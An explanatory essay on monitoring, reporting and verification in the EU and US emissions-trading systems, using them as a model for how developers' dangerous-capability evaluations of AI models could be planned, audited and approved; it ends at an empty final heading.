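# Monitoring, reporting and verification in emissions trading as a model for AI evaluation

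## How emissions trading checks what companies report, and why AI testing is compared with it

Monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) is the yearly cycle in which a company measures its greenhouse gas emissions, reports them to a public authority and has an outside firm check the report. Emissions trading systems depend on MRV because companies pay for emissions that they have counted themselves. Developers of the most capable AI models similarly test their own models for dangerous abilities, and other people have to decide how far to believe the results. How much those people can learn from emissions trading depends on which part of it they copy, because inspectors can trace only some of the claims made in carbon markets back to a meter.

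### Caps, allowances and surrender

In emissions trading, a government first sets a cap on the total that a group of plants may emit in a given period. It then issues permits up to that total, some free and some at auction. In the European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005 and covers the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, these permits are called allowances. Under the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the law behind the system, an allowance is a transferable permit to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. For each tonne a plant emits, its operator must later surrender, or hand back, one allowance. Operators that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to operators that can't. Total emissions stay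 within the cap regardless of who makes the cuts, provided all emissions are counted.

Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) reported that an allowance cost €78.58 on 17 July 2026 and that the system covered 40% of EU emissions. The cap currently falls by 4.3% a year and will fall by 4.4% a year from 2028, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *EU ETS Review*. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the decline after 2030, but the Parliament and the member states have yet to negotiate the proposal.

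Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues (2026) recount in *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* that the EU introduced reporting and the carbon price together, without a trial period for reporting. Germany overestimated its plants' emissions by roughly 20 million tonnes and based decisions about allowances on the wrong figure. In *Reflections on MRV in an Era of Climate Policy Sluggishness*, Gillenwater (2014) attributes the price collapse in the system's first phase (2005–2007) to this kind of carelessness, and thinks the embarrassment did much to get policy makers to discuss MRV at all. The EU has since introduced reporting before carbon pricing in new sectors. Shipping companies, for example, began reporting in 2018 but had to surrender allowances only for emissions from 2024 onward.

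### One plant's year

The operator of a hypothetical gas-fired power station needs an approved monitoring plan before 1 January 2026 to cover the station's emissions for that calendar year. The plan sets out what the station will measure and how. *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), the European Commission's guide for plant operators, likens it to a recipe. The operator also has a Union Registry account, which works much like an online bank account but holds allowances instead of money.

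Through the year the station's meters record how much gas it burns. Plants that burn fossil fuel mostly do not measure carbon dioxide in the chimney. They calculate it:

emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the energy in a tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. As an illustration with round figures, a power station that fully burns 100,000 tonnes of gas, at 48 gigajoules a tonne and 0.056 tonnes of carbon dioxide a gigajoule, emits 268,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A station that produces only electricity generally gets no free allowances, so at the July 2026 price its operator would pay about €21.1 million to cover those emissions. Understating the amount of gas by 1% would cut the bill by about €211,000.

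The verifier, the outside firm that checks the operator's emissions report, starts well before the year ends. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), the European Commission's guide to the checking rules, recommends that the first risk analysis begin by September, so that the operator has time to correct what the verifier finds. The verifier can demand anything it considers relevant, including fuel slips and meter calibration certificates, and it normally visits the site. Its written report lists the errors the operator failed to correct and gives an opinion on whether the emissions figure is satisfactory. The verifier gives this opinion with reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence.

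The operator must send both reports to the regulator by 31 March 2027, though some member states set an earlier deadline, but not before 28 February. If the verifier has not found the emissions report satisfactory, the operator cannot transfer allowances to anyone until a verifier does, and the regulator makes its own conservative estimate of the emissions. If the verifier was satisfied but listed points for improvement, the operator has until 30 June to explain how it will address them, according to the calendar of Ireland's regulator, the EPA.

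The operator's last step is to surrender allowances by 30 September 2027, when the station is already nine months into monitoring the next year. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* and the Danish Business Authority's *Compliance*, updated in March 2026, both give this date. The Commission's 2022 guide still shows 30 April, which the EU changed by an amendment in 2023. An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne not covered, and still owes the missing allowances.

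### Who picks the verifier and who pays

Four parties share this work. The operator is the company that runs the plant. The competent authority is the public regulator that each member state designates. It approves the plan, receives the reports and imposes penalties. The verifier gives its opinion on the operator's report. The accreditation body is the national organisation that licenses verifiers and supervises them, partly by sending staff to observe them on a site visit.

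Each operator must hire and pay its own verifier, and may choose one licensed in another member state. The regulator takes no part in the hiring. This arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest, and the main safeguard is that the accreditation body can suspend, narrow or withdraw the verifier's licence.

In China, by contrast, provincial authorities select and pay the verification agencies, Dünnenberger and colleagues report. An interviewee from a development organisation told them that past fraud, in which consultants and emitters colluded to submit false data, had confirmed the need for this arrangement. However, no accreditation body has yet licensed the Chinese agencies, so they lack the supervision that Europe relies on for its verifiers.

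Gillenwater wanted verifiers to work for regulators, and regulators' own staff to join the verification team, which would move Europe's system and others closer to China's. His evidence came from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme in which verifiers worked for the developers of the projects they checked. Conflicts of interest and doubts about competence arose there from the start. R. Geres, an expert whom Dünnenberger and colleagues interviewed about the EU, defends outside verifiers, arguing that the technical knowledge is usually found outside government. The two positions can be combined, because a regulator that lacks the knowledge can still choose and pay outsiders who have it.

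### Allowances and offset credits

The CDM's troubles do not carry over directly to the power station, because its verifiers were checking something else. An allowance is a permission to emit, and the verifier behind it checks what a plant actually released. An offset credit is a certificate for one tonne that a project developer claims to have avoided or removed, for example by protecting a forest. To work out how many credits a project has earned, the developer needs a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project:

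credits = baseline emissions − measured emissions

If a developer sets the baseline at 10,000 tonnes and measures emissions of 6,000, the project earns 4,000 credits. But if emissions without the project would really have been 7,000 tonnes, only 1,000 of those credits represent a real reduction. The other 3,000 don't offset any of the emissions that buyers use them to cover. The measurement of 6,000 tonnes was correct, but a baseline about 43% too high gave the project four times as many credits as it should have earned.

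Nobody can measure what the baseline should have been, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. The same is true of additionality, the condition that the project would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. If the developer would have done the same thing anyway, the true baseline equals the measured emissions and the right number of credits is zero. Offset programmes deal with this by having outsiders check each project twice. Validation, before registration, covers the project's design, and verification covers its results. A validator can judge whether the argument for a baseline is plausible and follows the programme's rules, but can't check the baseline against records, as the power station's verifier can check reported emissions against the gas bill.

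Metering has its own difficulties. Dünnenberger and colleagues point out that carbon dioxide from burning fuel is comparatively easy to quantify, while emissions from the chemistry of cement or aluminium production, methane leaks and nitrous oxide releases are harder to measure and verify. Still, these are problems of measuring a quantity that exists. Gillenwater calls the single installation the bedrock of MRV, and he draws a practical rule from the experience that where companies have a reason to cheat, a regulator may do better with a less scientifically precise measure that a verifier can check easily than with a more precise one that a verifier cannot.

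Governments differ widely in how much they let companies use offsets in emissions trading. The EU ETS has accepted no offsets since its current phase began in 2021, although the Commission's July 2026 proposal includes buying 260 million international credits from 2036. California lets companies meet up to 6% of their obligation with offsets. The Canadian province of Alberta allows up to 90% from 2026, so a plant there could meet most of its obligation with credits calculated against baselines.

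### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. To test for cyberattacks, for instance, testers might place the model in a closed-off computer network, give it a target machine and ordinary hacking tools, and count how often it breaks in. The developer then compares the result with its safety framework, the published document where it sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do at each level, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release.

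The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to show its full ability. They can reword the instructions, allow more time or more attempts, connect better software, or train the model further on similar tasks. A model that fails after an afternoon of this work may succeed after a month of it. Success therefore proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it.

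Such a test has features of both the power station and the forest project. The logs of what the model did are records much like a fuel meter's, and an outsider can check whether the developer counted the successes correctly. But a developer would like to conclude from a low score that the model cannot do the task at all, and that depends on what the model would have done under better elicitation. In that respect the conclusion resembles a baseline, though it is easier to challenge because another team can try harder with the same model, if the developer gives them access.

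Developers run most of these tests themselves. They have the model first, and they have the computing power and the staff who know how the model behaves. Outsiders mostly work from public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

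Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors get secure access to non-public information, verify what AI developers claim and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Companies that grade "their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, they argue, and governments on their own may lack the expertise, capacity and speed. They also think publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details should stay confidential and the rest take an expert to interpret. Developers would continue to run their own tests, much as operators in emissions trading read their own meters. Several of the authors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the answer, though their account of what auditors can do at present is modest. They distinguish four levels of assurance and place the best current practice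 at the lowest. They consider the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

Much of the rest of their plan has a counterpart in the EU ETS. They recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke licences, which is roughly the job of a national accreditation body. They are less satisfied than the EU has been with how auditors are usually paid, and call for urgent work on ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. However, their opening examples are consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains rather than emissions trading.

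### Compute permits, a different borrowing

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article by Joel Christoph that the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, explicitly compares AI governance with carbon markets, but it borrows the cap and the tradable permit rather than the verification cycle. Under its proposal, a regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, cap the total compute (the processing power used to train models) available for them in a given period, and require developers to obtain tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer. For illustration, a developer with strong safeguards might need 80 permits for a run of 100 units, and one with weak safeguards might need 150. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and permit auctions could pay for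 audit capacity in countries that have none.

Compute is attractive as a measure because cloud companies already meter, log and bill it. Christoph compares this with measuring emissions at the smokestack, but compute is more like the gas a power station burns, since both are inputs that somebody has to buy. Gas use can be converted into carbon dioxide emissions with a well-established factor, but there is no such factor for converting compute into harm. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm", and he also expects trouble from developers who split a large run into pieces that each stay under the threshold. He presents the permits as one of several layers, alongside evaluations and incident reporting.

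His scheme would need something like a monitoring plan, an annual report and a licensed verifier, but he does not describe any of these. The compute is metered, but the multiplier comes from evaluations of safeguards and misuse risk. Under a cap, a developer would have a financial stake in the result of each evaluation, just as the station's operator has a financial stake in the gas figures.

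## Writing the monitoring plan and getting it approved

In a monitoring plan, the operator commits to a method of counting emissions before knowing the total. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), known in the field as the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, sets out what the plan must contain. AI developers' closest equivalent is a safety framework, which each developer approves for itself.

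### From the meter to the report

A plan begins with the plant's boundary. The operator lists every emission source (a part of the plant that releases greenhouse gas) and every source stream (a fuel or material that causes emissions), leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice. The list covers start-ups, shut-downs and emergencies as well as normal running, but excludes vehicles. The gas-fired power station from the previous section might have two source streams, the gas for its turbine and the diesel for its emergency generator.

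For each source stream, the operator describes the method it will use, including the formulas (worked through in the next section) and the origin of any default values. It gives each meter's exact location, measuring range and uncertainty. If a laboratory analyses the fuel, the operator names the laboratory and describes how staff take the samples.

The plan also covers the data flow, which is the path a reading takes from the meter to the annual report. Control activities are the checks along the way, such as calibrating the meter or comparing its readings with the supplier's invoices. The operator keeps the full procedures in separate documents and summarises each one in the plan, noting which post is responsible and where the records are kept. The authority and the verifier can ask for the full text, and the records must be clear enough for them to reproduce the emissions figure.

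Along with the plan, the operator submits evidence that its meters are accurate enough and a risk assessment showing that its checks match the risk of error. If one employee reads a meter by hand and types the figure into a spreadsheet, for example, the operator might need a second employee to check the entries.

### How accurate the measurements must be

The required accuracy depends mainly on the plant's size. Category A plants emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year, category B plants emit more than 50,000 and up to 500,000, and category C plants emit more than 500,000. The operator works out the category from the plant's average annual verified emissions in the previous trading period. If the power station's average matches its 268,800 tonnes for 2026, it belongs in category B.

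The Commission defines levels of accuracy called tiers. There are four tiers for the quantity of fuel burned, and each sets a maximum uncertainty over the whole year at a 95% confidence level.

| Tier | Permitted uncertainty in the fuel quantity | Equivalent for the power station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±20,160 tonnes |
| 2 | ±5% | ±13,440 tonnes |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±6,720 tonnes |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±4,032 tonnes |

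Category B and C plants must normally use the highest tier, so the station needs tier 4 for its gas. Category A plants have lower minimum tiers. Very small source streams are exempt from the tiers, so the station's operator can make a conservative estimate of the diesel generator's emissions as long as they are below about 5,400 tonnes a year, or 2% of the total. Verifiers do not treat uncertainty within the permitted range as an error, so the choice of tier also determines how imprecise the operator's figures can be.

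An operator can use a lower tier for a major source stream if it shows the authority that the required tier is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. Category C plants can drop one tier on these grounds, and category A and B plants can drop up to two. If the operator submits an improvement plan, the authority can allow an even lower tier for a transitional period, but not below tier 1. If even tier 1 is infeasible or unreasonably expensive, the operator may be able to use a method outside the tiers. It must then calculate its uncertainty every year and keep the figure for the whole plant within 7.5%, 5% or 2.5%, depending on the category.

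The authority tests a claim of unreasonable cost with a formula. It compares the yearly cost of the better equipment, spread over its working life, with this benefit:

benefit = (current uncertainty − required uncertainty) × average annual emissions × €80

If the station's meter has an uncertainty of 2.5%, reducing it to 1.5% would be worth 1% × 268,800 × €80, or €215,040 a year. The operator would have to buy a meter that cost €150,000 a year, but could refuse one that cost €250,000. It can't claim that the cost of improvements is unreasonable if they total €4,000 a year or less.

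The €80 represents the price of an allowance and is close to the market price in July 2026. An earlier version of the rule, published on the British government's legislation site as *Chapter II Monitoring Plan*, used €20. At that price the benefit would have been only €53,760, and the operator could have refused the cheaper meter too. In the version of the rules published by the legal information service Better Regulation, an operator allowed to use a lower tier must justify it again in later reports and propose an upgrade once one becomes feasible at reasonable cost.

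### Changing an approved plan

Operators must check regularly whether the plan still fits the plant. They have to change it, for instance, when they start burning a new fuel, when they find that the old method gave wrong data, when a better method becomes available at reasonable cost, or when acting on a verifier's suggestion requires it.

Significant changes need the authority's approval. They include a new source stream, a different tier and a switch from calculating emissions to measuring them in the chimney. For lesser changes the operator only has to notify the authority, which may let it hold the notifications until 31 December.

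The operator can use the new version before the authority responds if it can reasonably assume that the change is minor, or if the old version would miss some emissions. In case of doubt, it monitors under both versions and keeps both sets of results. Once the authority approves the change, only the results from the new version count, beginning on that version's starting date. The operator also records every change, with the reasons and the dates of notification and approval.

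If the gas meter fails, the operator must use the best tier it can still achieve, or a conservative estimate if it can't achieve any. It must promptly tell the authority what went wrong, what it is doing in the meantime and when it expects to return to the plan.

### Approval does not settle everything

Article 7(5) of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which governs verification, requires the verifier to report a breach of the monitoring rules even if the authority approved the operator's plan. Suppose the authority approves the station's plan without noticing that it specifies a tier 2 meter and doesn't justify this on grounds of cost. The verifier must still report the problem, even if the operator follows the plan exactly.

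Under Article 7(6), if the operator starts burning a second fuel in May without getting the change approved, the verifier advises it to seek approval. If the approval arrives, the verifier continues, repeats or adapts its checks as needed. If the approval has not arrived by the time the verifier issues its report, it must state this in the report. The verifier must be independent of the authority as well as the operator, which matters because Article 7(5) can require it to expose the authority's mistake.

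### Who approves a safety framework

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are dated between April and September 2025, so companies revise these documents often.

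Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). Under the earlier policy, the company had committed to bring the risks from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also promises to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

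Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He also thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm. Even if GovAI is right, Anthropic had to convince its own board of the change, whereas an operator that finds its monitoring plan too demanding has to convince the authority with figures.

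Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

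Outside reviewers check Anthropic's work afterwards, and none of them approves the test methods in advance. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, which resembles the verifier's check that an operator followed its plan. External reviewers may also comment on the risk reports. Their review is compulsory when the trust asks for it or when a heavily redacted report covers a model capable of automating AI research.

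The EU has come closer to a public procedure with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The text of its safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to write a framework that includes:

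- the points during development at which it will run lighter tests
- its levels of risk, the criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each level
- estimates of when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far
- who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks, and how the framework will change

The signatory itself confirms the framework, at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and notifies the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. When it updates the framework, it must add a version number, a date and an explanation. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories must reassess the framework at least every 12 months and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that they must do the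 full risk assessment before significant updates as well as new releases.

So the AI Office receives much of what a competent authority would, but the Code does not make developers wait for the Office's approval. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls, since 2 August 2026. It can therefore object to poor testing, though probably only after the developer has finished testing.

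A framework under the Code also needs less detail than a monitoring plan, only a "high-level description" of how the developer will assess and reduce risks. A template by METR (2025), based on the Code, adds headings for scientific standards, safety margins and the events that should trigger a reassessment. A developer could fill in all of these without saying which tests it will run on its next model.

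Approving a more specific plan would take expertise rather than a large staff. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that these rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### A test plan with the same fields

The table shows part of the power station's plan beside a plan for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The details of both are invented.

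| Field | Power station | Cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | All fuel burned on the site, including in emergencies | Attacks on computer networks by the model working alone |
| Sources or tasks | Gas for the turbine, diesel for the generator | 20 practice networks, most of them never published |
| Version | Version 3 of the plan, valid from 1 January 2026 | The exact version of the model, with its safeguards switched off |
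| Method | Calculation from the quantity of fuel | A network counts as broken if the model retrieves a hidden file in any of 10 attempts |
| Instruments | Gas meter, with its location, range and uncertainty | Test software that logs every command |
| Accuracy or effort | Tier 4, ±1.5% | Elicitation budget of two engineers for four weeks, plus a fixed amount of computing power |
| Data flow | From meter to monthly record to annual report | From logs to scores to test report |
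| Control activities | Calibration, comparison with invoices | A second team rescores a sample and checks whether the model had already seen the answers |
| Stopping rule | The year ends on 31 December | Testing ends when the budget runs out or the model has broken into six networks |
| Threshold | None, because every tonne costs an allowance | Six networks, which triggers stronger safeguards before release |

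Most of the rows carry over easily. The stopping rule matters much more for the AI developer, because the operator's measurements end on a fixed date whatever they show. Suppose the model has broken into five networks after two weeks. Without a stopping rule, the developer could stop there and report a result below the threshold of six. Under the plan, the developer has to keep testing for two more weeks. Stopping early after the sixth success does no harm, since further failures could not show that the model lacks the ability.

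The row on accuracy applies poorly to AI evaluation. A tier limits how far the measured quantity of gas may be from the true one, and engineers can check a meter against a reference standard. No such standard exists for a model's full ability, so the test plan can specify the testers' effort but can't limit their error. The cost formula has no counterpart either, because no market prices an ability that the testers missed. A developer that wanted to spend two weeks on elicitation instead of four would have to justify this in words, and the approver would have to use its judgement.

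### Whether tests fixed in advance go stale

Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to such a plan. It relied on tests specified beforehand, which the board was to approve, and included figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation. The company dropped these in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that specific methods could become outdated as research progressed. In the current version, Anthropic still says it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

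These are good objections to a fixed plan, but operators do change their plans. Suppose new hacking software comes out in the third week of the cyber evaluation. If the developer followed the rules for power stations, it would notify the approver, test the model with and without the new software, and keep both results. The plan would also set only a minimum, so the developer could look for new risks as soon as it thought of them.

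Time is a harder problem, because an AI developer may want to release a model within weeks of testing it. A power station reports once a year, so the authority has months to consider a change. With an AI model, slow approval would either delay the release or come too late to matter. One solution would be to let the developer adopt extra attempts and better software at once, since these can only reveal more of what the model can do. The developer would still need approval to drop tasks, shorten the testing or raise the threshold. The emissions rules already allow something similar when the old plan would miss emissions, as the operator needn't wait for approval to change it.

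Replacing one set of tasks with another is harder to assess than replacing a meter. An authority can compare two meters by their uncertainty, but it has no such scale for two sets of practice networks. Running both sets on the same model would at least show whether the new one was easier or harder, though this would require more testing.

Outside approval would make the most difference to thresholds. Anthropic revised at least one of its thresholds in April, May and July 2026. The July change concerned the threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross it if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company published its reasons, much as an emissions trading operator records its own. An outside authority might well have accepted those reasons, but Anthropic would have had to persuade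 it before the new threshold took effect.

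## Measuring emissions by calculation or by continuous monitor

An operator can calculate its emissions from the fuel a plant uses, as most do in Europe, or measure the gas leaving the chimney. The United States relied more on measurement in its Acid Rain Program, the sulphur dioxide trading system it created in 1990. Researchers have since compared the two methods at the same plants and found that the results can differ by 10% or more.

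### Calculating from fuel

The formula from the first section works for coal as well as gas. A small coal-fired plant that burns 100,000 tonnes a year might have these figures for fuel quantity, energy content, emission factor and oxidation factor:

100,000 t × 25 GJ/t × 0.0946 t CO2/GJ × 1 = 236,500 t CO2

Because the formula only multiplies, an error in any input changes the result by the same percentage. If the plant's scales read 2% low, the operator underreports emissions by 4,730 tonnes. A 2% error in the energy content or the emission factor would have the same effect. If two inputs are both 2% low, the result is almost 4% low, but if one is 2% low and the other 2% high, the errors nearly cancel. If two inputs each have a random, independent error of 2%, the combined uncertainty is about 2.8% (the square root of 2² + 2²).

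Better scales reduce only part of the error in calculated emissions. The ±1.5% limit in the previous section applies to the quantity of fuel, while laboratories determine its energy and carbon content from samples. Coal varies between deliveries, so an operator who weighs it perfectly can still miscalculate emissions by sampling it badly.

### Measuring in the chimney

A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) consists of an analyser that measures the concentration of a gas, a monitor that measures how much exhaust flows up the chimney, and a computer that records both. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the arithmetic in EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), named after the part of the federal regulations that governs monitoring:

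hourly emissions = constant × concentration × exhaust flow × moisture correction

Suppose that in one hour the monitors at the coal plant record 12% carbon dioxide and a flow of 4.8 million cubic feet, both including water vapour, so that no moisture correction is needed. The constant for carbon dioxide is 0.00000057 US tons per cubic foot for each percentage point:

0.00000057 × 12 × 4,800,000 = 32.8 US tons, or 29.8 tonnes

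If the plant burned 12.5 tonnes of coal in that hour, the fuel formula gives 29.6 tonnes of CO2, which is within 1% of the CEMS figure in this invented example. If the flow monitor read 5% high, the CEMS figure would rise to 31.3 tonnes, and the error would not show up in the concentration reading.

Moisture can cause a larger error. Some analysers dry the gas before measuring it, but flow monitors always include the water vapour. If the exhaust is 8% water vapour, an operator who forgot to correct for this difference would overstate emissions by almost 9%.

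The computer averages the readings for each hour. It needs at least one reading from each 15-minute period in which the plant burned fuel, or two in the hour during calibration and maintenance. With fewer readings, the whole hour is invalid and the operator has to use a backup or enter a substitute figure.

### Why the Acid Rain Program required monitors

The programme covers power plant units that burn fossil fuel and serve a generator of more than 25 megawatts. EPA argues that a market in emissions needs a complete hourly record, and that a ton from one plant has to equal a ton from any other. Sulphur dioxide also makes calculation harder because many coal plants have scrubbers that remove it from the exhaust, so the amount that escapes depends on both the sulphur in the coal and how well the scrubber is working.

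Units that burn coal or other solid fuels must generally use a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS), while those that burn oil or gas can often calculate their emissions instead. Pipeline gas contains so little sulphur that the operator can calculate sulphur dioxide emissions by multiplying the energy content of the fuel burned by a standard emission rate.

The rules are looser for carbon dioxide, which the programme records but does not trade. *§ 75.10 General operating requirements*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), allows operators to calculate these emissions from the carbon in the fuel. In 2009 no coal-fired unit in the programme used this method. These units generally needed a flow monitor for sulphur dioxide anyway, and operators can use the same monitor for both gases.

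EPA expects most plants to use a continuous emission monitoring system (CEMS), according to its *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025), but plants do not necessarily use one for every gas. In EPA's carbon dioxide data for 2004, about 61% of power plants had calculated figures, according to Ackerman and Sundquist (2008).

### Testing the monitors

Before an operator can trade on readings from a CEMS, it must submit a monitoring plan, test the equipment and apply for certification. The regulators then have 120 days to respond. If they don't respond and the equipment passed its tests, it is certified by default, so a slow regulator does not delay the plant.

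After that, the operator has to keep testing. The main tests for a sulphur dioxide monitor are:

| Test | How often | What the tester compares | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Daily | The monitor's readings with two gases of known concentration | ±5% of the span, roughly the top of the scale |
| Linearity | Quarterly | The monitor's readings with low, middle and high reference gases | ±5% of each gas's concentration |
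| Relative accuracy | Once or twice a year | The monitor with a separate reference measurement in the same chimney | 10% |
| Bias | With each relative accuracy test | Whether the monitor reads systematically low | If so, the operator must raise later readings |

For the daily test, the operator feeds the gas through as much of the system as possible, including the filters and sampling lines, because even an accurate analyser gives a wrong reading if a line leaks.

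The relative accuracy test needs at least nine paired runs. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), a compliance publisher's copy of the rule, sets out the calculation:

relative accuracy = (size of average difference + confidence margin) ÷ reference average

Suppose the reference instrument averages 500 parts per million over nine runs and the plant's monitor averages 485, an average difference of 15. If the differences have a standard deviation of 13, the confidence margin is 2.306 × 13 ÷ √9, or about 10. The relative accuracy is (15 + 10) ÷ 500, or 5%, and the monitor passes.

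It fails the bias test, however, because the average difference of 15 is larger than the margin of 10, which suggests that the monitor is reading low, and not just by chance. From the next hour, the operator must multiply its readings by 1 + 15 ÷ 485, or 1.031. If the monitor had averaged 515 instead, the operator would have made no adjustment and would have needed allowances for the excess until it fixed the monitor. The rule therefore gives operators a reason to repair monitors that read high.

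The correction does not apply to earlier readings, so if a monitor has been reading low for months, this rule does not raise the operator's reported emissions for that period. The bias test covers flow monitors but not carbon dioxide analysers, though a corrected flow reading also raises the carbon dioxide total.

All these tests depend on the reference being accurate. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) added minimum competency standards for the testers and a programme to check the calibration gases.

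### What happens when both methods cover the same plants

*Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (Quick, 2013) compared EPA's CEMS data for 2009 with emissions calculated from fuel records that the plants had sent to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. The two results for individual plants varied by ±10.8%. For the coal plant above, a difference of that size would be about 25,500 tonnes, worth €2 million at the July 2026 allowance price.

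Quick concluded that the fuel calculations were more accurate. The differences varied with how testers had certified the flow monitors, though this did not explain all of the error in the CEMS data. The rules allow several reference methods for measuring flow. Some correct for gas that travels up the chimney at an angle, and others for gas that slows down near the walls. Monitors on two identical chimneys could therefore pass the same test and still give different emissions figures.

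Ackerman and Sundquist, in *Comparison of two U.S. power-plant carbon dioxide emissions data sets*, had also found significant differences between emissions figures from chimney monitoring and those calculated from fuel. Some of the differences had causes other than the instruments, such as the different accounting methods that EPA and the EIA used for plants that produce both heat and power and for plants that burn biomass.

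The errors can go in either direction. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, compared the fuel use that utilities reported to EPA and to the EIA for two coal-fired units. For 2013, Duke Energy reported 14.8% less fuel use at Roxboro Unit 2 to EPA than to the EIA, while for 2011 Georgia Power reported 11.5% more to EPA for Scherer Unit 3. Two units are too few to generalize about coal plants, but Roxboro shows that a CEMS figure can be well below the fuel figure even under rules that correct only low readings.

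The group also noticed that operators can benefit from readings that are biased high. EPA was proposing to base future allowances on past reported emissions, so a bias that costs a plant money in one year could earn it more allowances later.

### Costs and remaining errors

An operator using a CEMS has to buy and maintain the analysers, flow monitor and computer, calibrate them daily and arrange the relative accuracy tests. EPA warns that doing without a backup monitor may cost more than it saves, because the figures substituted for long gaps in the data tend to be high. In return, the operator gets a measurement of what actually left the chimney, including the effect of any scrubber. The main weakness is the flow measurement, especially if the reference method has the same bias as the monitor.

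Calculation takes less equipment than continuous monitoring. Under the US rules, a gas-fired plant needs a fuel flowmeter, normally tested once a year, and a monthly figure for the gas's energy content. The rules allow the meter an error of up to 2% of its full scale, which is 4% of the reading at half the maximum flow. The operator can skip certification by using the gas supplier's billing meter, if that meter gives hourly figures and the two companies are not affiliated. The supplier has a reason to keep the meter accurate because it would lose money if the meter read low. The remaining errors come mostly from weighing and sampling. Calculation works badly for any pollutant that equipment removes after the fuel has burned.

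The choice between calculation and continuous monitoring matters more when governments link their trading systems. *Essential Elements of Robust MRV-Systems and Analysis of Their Relevance for Linking* (Hoffmann, Mühlpointner and colleagues, 2020) studies 13 trading and monitoring schemes and names differences in measurement uncertainty as one of four risks. If plants in one system measured their emissions 5% too low and plants in the other measured correctly, the first group would need 5% fewer allowances for the same emissions.

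Quick's results favour calculation for carbon dioxide from a single well-understood fuel, but the case for a CEMS is much stronger for sulphur dioxide from coal. An operator that can afford both methods can usefully check one against the other, because a flow monitor and a set of scales are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

### Calibrating a test of an AI model

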